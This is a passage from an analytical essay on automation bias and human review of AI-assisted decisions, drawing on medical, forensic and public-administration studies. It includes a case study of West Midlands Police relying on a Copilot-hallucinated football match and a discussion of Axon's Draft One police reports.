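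Part of the trouble is that a language model writes its reasons by the same process as its recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that the result is a plausible story rather than a record of how the model reached the recommendation. The argument for a bad recommendation is therefore about as fluent as the argument for a good one.

People who know the subject seem better able to reject a machine's wrong findings. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions. A wrong AI diagnosis lowered the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. A correct diagnosis helped them more when it came with an explanation, so explanations seem to have made them rely more on the AI whether it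 was right or wrong. The physicians were much harder to mislead. Explanations did not significantly change how much the AI improved their accuracy, but with explanations their confidence better reflected whether they were right.

The MIT Solve experts, by contrast, were as easily led as anyone, probably because of the kind of question they were judging. A physician can check an explanation of a skin lesion against the picture, but an expert who reads that a venture "lacks novelty" has nothing firm to check that claim against, so a well-written paragraph may be enough to persuade them. Many official decisions depend on judgements like this, such as whether an applicant is credible or a risk is acceptable.

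Citations ought to be safer than rationales, because the reader can look at the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, drawn from a pool of 320. For every question the physician:

1. chose an answer unaided;
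2. saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used;
3. judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer;
4. kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers again left the system to make its own mistakes. They never told the physicians which answers were wrong.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them. In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them.

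How physicians read the citations largely explains whether they kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it. The study required physicians to rate every passage, so those who saw support had checked the sources but mistaken a passage about the right disease for proof of the wrong answer. People presumably check less in an ordinary clinic or office, where nobody requires a rating.

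The study can't prove that the citations caused the switches, because there were only 23 cases and the physicians decided for themselves which citations looked supportive. Still, it gives a reason to qualify the advice to demand a page reference for every statement. A reference works well for checking whether a letter contains a certain sentence, but less well when the reader has to judge whether that sentence supports a conclusion.

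*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Why reviewers go along

A reviewer may agree with a wrong finding because she never looked for evidence against it, because she looked but gave the machine's view too much weight, or because the finding fit what she already believed. The signed form looks the same in each case, but a fix for one may not work for another. For example, more time doesn't help a reviewer who has read the evidence and still trusts the machine over herself.

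The clearest evidence that people don't look comes from Skitka's students, who missed an event shown on their gauges because nothing had prompted them to look. Mouse clicks recorded in the MIT Solve study hint at the same thing. Evaluators who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it. That could mean that looking leads to disagreement, or that people who already disagree look for reasons to support their view. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently.

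The dermatology study shows more clearly than the mammogram research how much weight people give a machine's view. A radiologist who agrees with a false rating may have trusted it too much or looked less carefully. The dermatologists had already committed to an answer, so those who switched from a right answer to a wrong one must have given CORA's view, or the passages it cited, more weight than their own judgment.

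Among decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 where the physician saw a supporting citation. A physician who switched to CORA's answer every time would have been right 84% of the time, so giving the citations that much weight was reasonable, even for the 15 physicians who abandoned right answers. Where physicians saw no support, they trusted CORA too little given the odds, because it was still right in 50 of 75 cases and they took its right answer in only 17 of those 50.

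The best evidence for selective acceptance comes from public administration. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments from the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm. But in an experiment with about 900 participants, they were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with about 1,300 civil servants. They suggested that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to pursue parents over childcare benefits. That explanation is plausible, but researchers cannot test it by repeating the experiment without the scandal.

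American research on criminal justice supports the same conclusion. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score used it in a way that raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants were lay people, and judges may do better or worse. The West Midlands Police case, described in a later section, also involved confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks.

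Neither project used a language model. The recent trials are mostly medical, so applying their numbers to a benefits office or a magistrates' court is extrapolation.

### Reviewers who reject good advice

People with a good AI system often do much worse than the system does alone. Automation bias cannot fully explain this, because people who deferred to the system would do about as well as it does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results sobering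 for people who believe in collaboration between humans and AI.

*AI Consilium* describes a later trial on decisions about patient care in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer. They still did not reliably score higher than GPT-4 alone.

In a field experiment, economists added GPT-4 to an organisation's process for screening would-be teachers. When GPT-4 screened candidates alone, hiring success rose by about 11 percentage points, an improvement of 73%. When it only advised human evaluators, they frequently overrode it, and hiring success did not improve. An auditor who looked for human involvement would have found plenty of it, despite the lack of improvement.

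The dermatologists rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it. They accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice at almost the same rate, about 64%, so they were not deferring blindly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers checked whether physicians simply adopted assessments that a language model had prepared for them. When the researchers tried to identify which notes came from physicians who had the model's help, they did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they are weaker evidence on automation bias, because this kind of comparison could miss a physician who accepted one serious error a month.

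Expertise protects reviewers from a machine's errors, but inconsistently. The most experienced radiologists resisted false ratings about twice as often as the least experienced, and the primary care physicians resisted bad explanations that fooled lay people. At MIT Solve, expertise made no difference. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had medical degrees and training in AI.

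### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two co-workers at MIT pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve on the stronger partner when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before the present generation of models. Meta-analyses of language models in medicine from 2026, which *AI Consilium* summarises, also find that clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was substantial. Beating clinicians alone is an easier test than beating the AI alone, which would show that the clinician adds something.

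The dermatology study allows a direct comparison, because its counts show what would have happened under other ways of using the same answers:

| What the physician does | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original answer | 521 (70.8%) |
| Decides case by case, as the physicians did | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always takes CORA's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Always sides with whoever is right | 692 (94.0%) |

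The physicians' judgement made the final answers worse than CORA's own. The last row shows 48 cases in which the physicians had the right answer and CORA did not, but they had no good way to tell which cases those were.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. In the same study, GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly answered 92.7% of a larger set of such questions without search. As models improve, reviewers who overrule them are more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

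A worked example shows how demanding the reviewer's job becomes. Suppose an AI system gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right and its reviewer, working alone, gets 80% right. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases:

AI right and reviewer wrong: 950 × 0.2 = 190

AI wrong and reviewer right: 50 × 0.8 = 40

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions with 95% accuracy, and a human reviewer disagrees with 230 of them. The AI is right in 190 of those cases and the reviewer in the other 40. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. If she corrects half of the 40 errors, she must overturn fewer than 20 of the 190 correct decisions, or about one in ten, to improve accuracy. In practice this is probably harder, because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, which leaves fewer than 40 errors that she would catch.

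The *override rate*, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the AI finding, therefore means little by itself. In this example, a rate of 4% could come from a reviewer who corrected every mistake she was able to see, or from one who picked 40 cases at random and changed most of them from right to wrong. Telling staff to override more often to prevent rubber-stamping will make decisions worse unless they also get better at choosing when to override.

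Reviewers are most likely to choose well when they know something the AI does not. The dermatologists had the same few lines of text as CORA, so their second look was a weaker reading of the same evidence. The officers who questioned Robert Williams had him in the room and could make a comparison that no face search, however accurate, could have made. An official who can telephone the claimant, or a doctor who can examine the patient, may be well placed to correct a system that would easily outperform them when both have only the written file.

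Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, it gets harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them properly. If a system is wrong once in 600 findings and an official reviews 30 a day, she will receive a wrong one about once a month. On almost all the other days, careful checking will turn up nothing, and a colleague who checks nothing will get the same results and go home earlier.

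## Arranging the review so that the signatory forms a judgement

An official who comes across one wrong finding a month will not stay alert just because her manager asks her to. The institution has more control over how it arranges her work than over her alertness, and it can start by deciding which files she has to review properly.

### Full review or a sample

An official who handles 30 findings in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 15 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, she can do ten. The office then has to triple its staff or choose which cases matter most.

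Telling the signatory to check everything is a poor solution. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The study examined how people experienced the work, so it doesn't establish which approach catches the most errors.

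Reviewing a sample takes much less work than reviewing every decision and gives the office a useful estimate of its error rate, but it leaves most of the wrong decisions in place. If an AI system clears 10,000 claims and is wrong about 1% of them, a random sample of 300 will turn up about three of the 100 mistakes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, adds that a mistake may already have done its harm by the time a sample reveals it. The briefing recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

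For benefits decisions, a reasonable rule is to review every finding that would stop a payment or accuse someone, before it takes effect, and to sample the rest. A claimant who wrongly loses her rent money can't wait for the error to show up in quarterly statistics. The rule doesn't apply everywhere, because with cancer scans a wrong "nothing found" may be the more dangerous mistake.

### What the reviewer sees

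A reviewer who checks only an AI summary, however thoroughly, has not reviewed the original documents. Reading all of them may take more time than the office has, so it could list, for each kind of decision, the documents a reviewer must open herself. She can use the summary to find her way around the rest. The order in which she reads the material also matters. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) recommends that a detective watch camera footage before reading what witnesses said about it.

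The wording of the task is easier to fix. American police use a ballistics database that proposes links between cartridge cases from different crimes, and its output states that the "lead must be confirmed" by a trained examiner. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, find it hard to imagine anything more suggestive. A benefits office makes the same mistake if its task list says "confirm suspected fraud". The office could ask a better question at no extra cost, such as "Who lived at this address from January to June?"

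The office should also hide the AI's score at first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared a perpetrator's face with the faces of three candidates, each shown with a similarity score that the researchers assigned at random. Participants thought the candidates with high scores looked more like the perpetrator. In that task, 74% picked somebody, although all the candidates were presumably innocent.

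### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a procedure for controlling what an examiner sees and when. It deals with circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has seen the suspect's fingerprint starts to find its features in the smudge from the crime scene, as the FBI's examiner did with Brandon Mayfield's. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out the version called linear sequential unmasking. Combined with a case manager, who controls what the examiner receives, it works like this:

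1. The case manager holds back information the examiner does not need, such as a suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and documents its features without seeing the suspect's sample.
3. The examiner records how confident they are in each of those judgements.
4. The examiner then receives the suspect's sample and makes the comparison.
5. If the comparison leads the examiner to revise the description of the trace, they log the change. They may revise a tentative judgement fairly easily. Changing a confident one calls for extra scrutiny, such as a review by another examiner who hasn't seen the first one's work, and a laboratory may forbid it altogether.

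An earlier version, from 2008, allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documenting a biased change only makes the bias easier to see. But they didn't want to ban changes, because the suspect's sample can also alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested other compromises, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add features but not delete any.

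An expanded version from 2021 covers expert decisions in general. Under this version, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts start with the actual evidence and examine the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The procedure is practical enough for casework, and Costa Rica's forensic laboratory has adopted it along with training and blind proficiency tests, as the US Department of Justice's *Department of Forensic Sciences Publishes Scientific Article on Mitigating Bias* reports.

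### The same steps in a benefits office

Suppose a woman claims benefits as the only adult in her household. An AI system compares her claim with other records, gives it a fraud score of 87 out of 100, and reports that she probably has an undeclared partner.

A colleague acting as case manager seals the score and the finding, and sends the officer the original documents with the neutral question about who lived there. But if the officer only receives suspicious files, she knows what the AI concluded before she opens one. The case manager can mix in the cleared claims that the office already planned to sample. The same reviews then give the office its error rate and make the AI's finding harder for the officer to guess.

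The officer reads the claim form, the tenancy agreement and six months of bank statements. She notes that only the claimant's name is on the tenancy and that a man sends her money every month. She writes that the claimant is probably the only adult living there, that she is moderately confident, and that she can't explain the transfers. The computer saves her entry with the time, and she can't overwrite it.

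Then she opens the finding. The AI has linked the man to a car registered at the claimant's address. She didn't know this, and she checks the vehicle record herself. Her first answer now looks weaker, so she phones the claimant, who explains that the man is her former husband. He pays child maintenance and never updated the car's registration when he moved out. The officer asks for the maintenance order and his current lease, and both support this account. She logs that the finding lowered her confidence and which documents restored it.

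The AI helped here by finding a record that she had missed. If she had switched to "undeclared partner" because of the 87 alone, her log would have contained a changed answer with no new fact beside it, and a second officer should then have looked at the file.

The comparison with forensic work is imperfect because a suspect's fingerprint is evidence, while a fraud score is an opinion about evidence, more like a colleague's conclusion. It is also much clearer what a fingerprint examiner needs to look at than what a benefits officer needs to look at.

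### Does judging first make people more accurate?

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two co-workers published an experiment with 199 people on *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a screen so that users have to think before they accept the AI's advice. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. The task was to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, which is very different from deciding whether someone committed fraud.

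Later tests of related safeguards are less encouraging. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their experiment with 308 lay people, who used a standard scoring tool and judged how likely a fictional offender was to reoffend. One group saw only the relevant facts, another also saw irrelevant ones before using the tool, and a third saw the irrelevant ones afterwards. Even though the researchers had told everyone the correct score from the tool, the irrelevant facts biased the judgements, and it made no difference when people saw them.

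Two critics objected that the irrelevant facts should not have been there, since the expanded procedure excludes them, and that real experts don't receive the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists have little guidance on which facts are relevant, so irrelevant ones do get in. They had given out the score so that everyone would start from the same point. Both sides have a case, but Oberlader and Verschuere's answer matters more for a benefits office, where someone must decide what to seal before anyone has judged the file.

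Hiding information doesn't always help either. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, compared fingerprint examiners with students and found that withholding case information from them had no effect. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes a study of deaths from a single gunshot, in which participants changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the surrounding circumstances, whatever order they saw the information in. That may have been sensible, because an autopsy alone often can't distinguish suicide from murder in such cases.

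The dermatologists who used CORA also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet some still gave up right answers and others kept wrong ones. Committing first may have made some of them stubborn, but the study can't show whether it did, because no group saw CORA's answer first.

So an office should expect at most a modest gain in accuracy. The stronger reason to record a first judgement is that an auditor can then see what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI finding and what changed her mind.

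### Who can afford to disagree

Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare claims with tax data and sent out debt notices, staff were rewarded under targets for the number of notices they processed, and many notices went out without a proper review.

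More time would have helped in both places, but only if staff could also disagree safely. Loyalty to an employer affects reviewers too. The EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Training helps somewhat, especially if staff practise on cases that the system got wrong, but flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training. The reviewer also needs to know the subject, including skills such as reading a tenancy agreement, which a course on AI won't teach.

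Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm. One argument for this is that many overrides make decisions worse. But tired staff will agree with the algorithm if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a meeting. The office should ask for short reasons whether staff agree or disagree.

The options that the software gives a reviewer also matter. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, like a driver who can only accept or reject a single route. In "involved interaction", the driver also helps decide when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road to take. They think involved interaction has the most potential to be safe, but it makes responsibility harder to assign because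 the result combines contributions from the person and the machine.

A second reviewer is expensive, and probably a waste if she knows the first one's answer. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher status. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study could not measure whether blind checks improved accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that eight of 40 blind firearms checks at a Houston laboratory led to a consultation because the two examiners had reached different conclusions. The examiners resolved all eight without a third examiner.

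In the benefits office, a blind check requires a second officer to spend another 45 minutes on the original documents without seeing the AI finding or the first officer's notes. It makes sense to reserve these checks for accusations of fraud and cases where an officer has reversed a confident first answer.

### What the signed statement should contain

If the officer's decision carries only her name and a date, it looks exactly like the decision of a colleague who glanced at the 87 and clicked. An itemised statement would separate them. In her case it could read:

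| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| What I examined myself | Claim form, tenancy agreement and six months of bank statements, all before I opened the AI finding |
| What I thought at that point | No other adult in the household. Moderately confident. Could not explain monthly transfers from a man |
| What I took from the AI | The link between this man and a car registered at the address. I then checked the vehicle record |
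| What I could not check | How the system arrived at 87, and whether it missed records that favour the claimant |
| What changed, and why | The car made me less sure. The maintenance order and his current lease restored my first view |
| What I decided, and whether I was free to decide otherwise | Payments continue. I did not need approval, and could have stopped them |

An auditor can test most of these lines. If the officer writes that she read the bank statements and the computer shows that she never opened them, she has made a specific false statement, which is much harder to excuse than a careless signature. The claimant also learns what to dispute. If the decision had gone against her, she could have explained the car.

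The line on what the officer could not check protects her as well, because with only a signature she would appear to vouch for the score along with everything else. It also gives the agency notice that nobody in the office can explain the score, and a manager who receives that entry 400 times can't plausibly claim to be surprised.

Forensic laboratories have a similar worksheet, published in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022), to help analysts apply the expanded unmasking procedure in real cases. One of its aims is to make decisions more transparent. It is less clear that filling in a form makes anyone more accurate, and staff who are short of time will paste in the same sentences every day. The entries therefore have to name particular documents, and the statement should be short enough to complete honestly. For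 a routine approval, the lines on what the signatory examined, what she took from the AI and what she could not check may be enough.

### Ben Green's objection

All of this assumes that human review is worth improving. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that governments should stop relying on it as their main protection. The paper surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight, and argues that they share two flaws: people can't reliably provide the oversight required, and because everyone assumes they can, the policies make bad systems seem acceptable to use.

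Green's example of the contradiction is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score at sentencing provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it is not allowed to change any. He argues that if the court did not trust the score, it should have kept judges from seeing it.

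He also argues that oversight rules shift blame down to the people who use a system. After Robert Williams's arrest, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed its users. Detroit's police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and called the investigation horrible. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

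Green points out that if reviewers became very good at catching errors, an agency would find it easier to defend a system that nobody should be using, such as one that expands surveillance. The agency could also cite an itemised statement in a press release to defend such a system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this use of the phrase "human in the loop" *humanwashing*, and advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

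Green wants the agency to justify the system before anyone uses it. The agency would have to explain in writing why the use is acceptable, whether the decision needs individual discretion, and how well the algorithm performs in rigorous tests. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it would have to test them together with the algorithm, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure: city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

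This order is right, and much of it is compatible with careful individual review. The EDPS treats review as one safeguard among several and warns against using it to excuse a defective system. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the institution, which assumes that reviewers will sometimes be biased or wrong. His measures include written justification, rotating the people who oversee the system, collective decisions and a right to go to court.

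Institutional approval can't replace the officer, because a council that votes on a fraud system sees its average performance and knows nothing about one claimant's former husband. But the officer can't tell from her own files that the system flags one group of claimants twice as often as it should. Green demands evidence that human reviewers improve decisions but offers little evidence that public approval does, and he concedes that getting the public properly involved remains an open challenge.

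An agency can act soonest on his demand for trials. It could give officers old files with known outcomes, showing one group the AI finding at the start, a second group the finding only after they had answered, and a third group no finding. If officers introduced as many errors as they corrected, whether they saw the finding before or after answering, the agency would have no grounds for calling their review a safeguard.

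## Keeping a record of what the AI contributed

The benefits officer's itemised statement is of little use to an auditor unless the office has also kept the AI finding. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, included a false statement in one of its reports. When MPs asked where it had come from, the chief constable gave two wrong explanations before he learned that an AI system had produced it. A member of staff had emailed the statement to one of his commanders four months before he found out.

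### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to host the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police recommended banning away fans, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The city's safety advisory group, in which the council consults the police, the club and others, agreed.

The ban caused a national row, and the home secretary asked the chief inspector of constabulary to examine the police's evidence. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. A letter to MPs from the then chief constable, Guildford (2026), supplies some of the missing dates, and so does the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who questioned him. (In a large operation, a gold commander sets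 the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part, such as intelligence.)

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager uses Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi last played in Britain. The results go by email to the silver commander, whose plan mentions them |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager presents the results at the first gold meeting. The force still expects to host the away fans |
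| 1 October | A chief inspector speaks to Dutch commanders by video and takes notes by hand. On 9 October he turns them into an email, and he does not keep the originals |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair, who has asked for a clearer rationale |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group decides that no away fans should attend |
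| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report dated the day before. It gives Maccabi's last match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place |

The West Ham match therefore first appeared in the written evidence eight days after the ban. The IOPC, the police watchdog, says the 24 October document underpinned the decision, but the group had already decided by then. Cooke found the 7 October briefing materially accurate, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags that another officer introduced. The 16 October briefing did not contain the later errors. Cooke adds that the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

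The written report still mattered because the chair had said the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and had asked for information robust enough for that purpose.

Some AI material did reach the group before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee found that the gold commander's letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. It also saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there came from a Copilot query. The committee did not specify which claims these were.

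Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to AI. Another was the claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. West Midlands Police's records of the Dutch briefing give the number as about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford told MPs that 5,000 was a "professional assumption" about the whole operation, which lasted several days. Nobody recorded the video call, so there is no way to check what the Dutch said.

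According to the same report, Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. But the Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Copilot may have reversed the story, or an officer may have misheard or misremembered it. The chief inspector's notes might have helped settle this, but they no longer exist.

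AI was probably not the main reason for the ban. Mark Roberts, who leads on football for Britain's police chiefs, called the conversation with the Dutch police the tipping point. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's case against the fans.

### How the result missed the force's checks

Football officers normally look up past fixtures in a national police system. The system held nothing on Maccabi's visits to Britain because no incidents had been recorded there, and the force's staff then searched the web. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, suggested that the lack of records had already answered their question, because it showed that the fans had caused no trouble.

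Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara defended such searches as good practice. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he also said that the search result came up at the first gold meeting, when the force still planned to receive the fans, so nobody had been looking for a reason to ban them. That is a fair point about the West Ham match, but it doesn't explain where the Amsterdam claims came from or why someone searched for them.

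Police staff normally assess an intelligence report, remove details that could expose the source, try to corroborate it and give it a code that governs who may see it. For this fixture the force had also appointed an intelligence bronze commander to collect all the intelligence in one place. Cooke found that some of the information in the 24 October report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing the report. The force had therefore not properly validated everything it relied on.

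The Copilot result may have seemed to have gone through those checks, because it came from the intelligence manager and then appeared in an official plan. In Detroit, too, each person could assume that someone earlier in the chain had checked the result.

The mistake would have been easy to find. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that Maccabi's last match in Britain was against Chelsea. He had attended it with 3,000 Maccabi fans, and he said the Metropolitan Police would have a report on it. The obvious next step after getting the West Ham result was to phone the police in London about that match, and they would have said it never took place. Cooke found that West Midlands Police had consulted only the Dutch police.

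### Why the chief constable denied it

On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the West Ham match was wrong and came from "some social media scraping". When an MP suggested that someone had done an AI search and pasted in the result, he replied, "No, not at all" (Birmingham Live, *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*, 2026). On 6 January he said that an officer had found nothing in the football system and had "basically googled" the last fixture, and he added, "We do not use AI." When the committee's chair asked whether he meant the AI function on Google, he said he had been told it was just a Google search.

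The force's football officer had in fact made a Google search, in addition to the intelligence manager's search with Copilot, which may be why the explanation lasted so long. Guildford wrote that he first heard about Copilot on 9 January, as the force prepared its response to the inspectors. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him or O'Hara. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not finding out after MPs first asked him about AI.

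Guildford, who has since retired, told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. The inspectors learned the truth from another interviewee, who told them clearly that the West Ham match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something a model has made up.

Neither Cooke's letter nor Guildford's gives the exact question or Copilot's reply. If the intelligence manager asked when Maccabi had played West Ham, the question made the mistake more likely, and staff need training in how to ask. If the manager asked only about Maccabi's last visit, Copilot supplied the wrong opponent unprompted. The reply may also have linked to a page that showed no such match, in which case opening the link would have been enough to catch the mistake. Asking Copilot again now would not settle these questions, because the tool has probably changed and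 many online articles now discuss the nonexistent West Ham match.

The force did have some rules. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports minutes of a meeting at which an officer said that a policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses had already been written. In a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief as *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, an MP said that the force was considering using AI at the time but had not authorised it. The JC also reports that the acting chief constable, Scott Green, later switched Copilot off across the force until it had guidelines. This was a sensible stopgap, but a permanent ban could backfire because staff who use a forbidden tool on their own phones have reason to hide it. An approved tool can save each exchange automatically.

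The inspectorate's final report came out in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence produced with AI. It also calls for new guidance telling members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and to have a human verify the material. A declaration on the cover would have warned the Birmingham group, but it would not have shown which statements in the document to check. To show that, a label has to stay attached to each statement as it is copied into other documents. The reference to the West Ham match passed from an email to a plan, a briefing and a report, and a note such as "Copilot, 5 September, not checked" could have gone with it.

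The IOPC has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It is investigating several people, including a member of staff who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The inquiries cover much more than Copilot, so it would be unfair to blame their whole cost on one missing note. But a saved copy of the exchange, filed with the report, would have answered the MPs' question on 1 December.

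### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

In Birmingham, people wrote the report and took some of its contents from AI. Some American police officers now sign reports that AI has drafted for them. The best-known product is Draft One, which Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, launched in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. The officer's camera records an incident, and software turns the audio into a transcript.
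2. The officer selects the type of incident and how serious it was.
3. A language model writes a narrative from the transcript. It does not use the video.
4. The officer fills in the gaps that the software has marked, corrects the text and confirms having reviewed it.
5. The officer copies the finished text into the department's records system and signs the report.

In *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia and Maass (2025) found that the product did not store the first draft. They quote an Axon manager who explained that this was deliberate because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

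Axon has a reasonable case. The recording still exists, so anyone can check the report against it. The officer takes responsibility for the final text, and nobody expects officers to keep every sentence they type and delete. The company also says the product saves a great deal of time. But in a randomised trial with a New Hampshire police department, published by Ian Adams and colleagues in 2024, officers using it finished their reports no faster.

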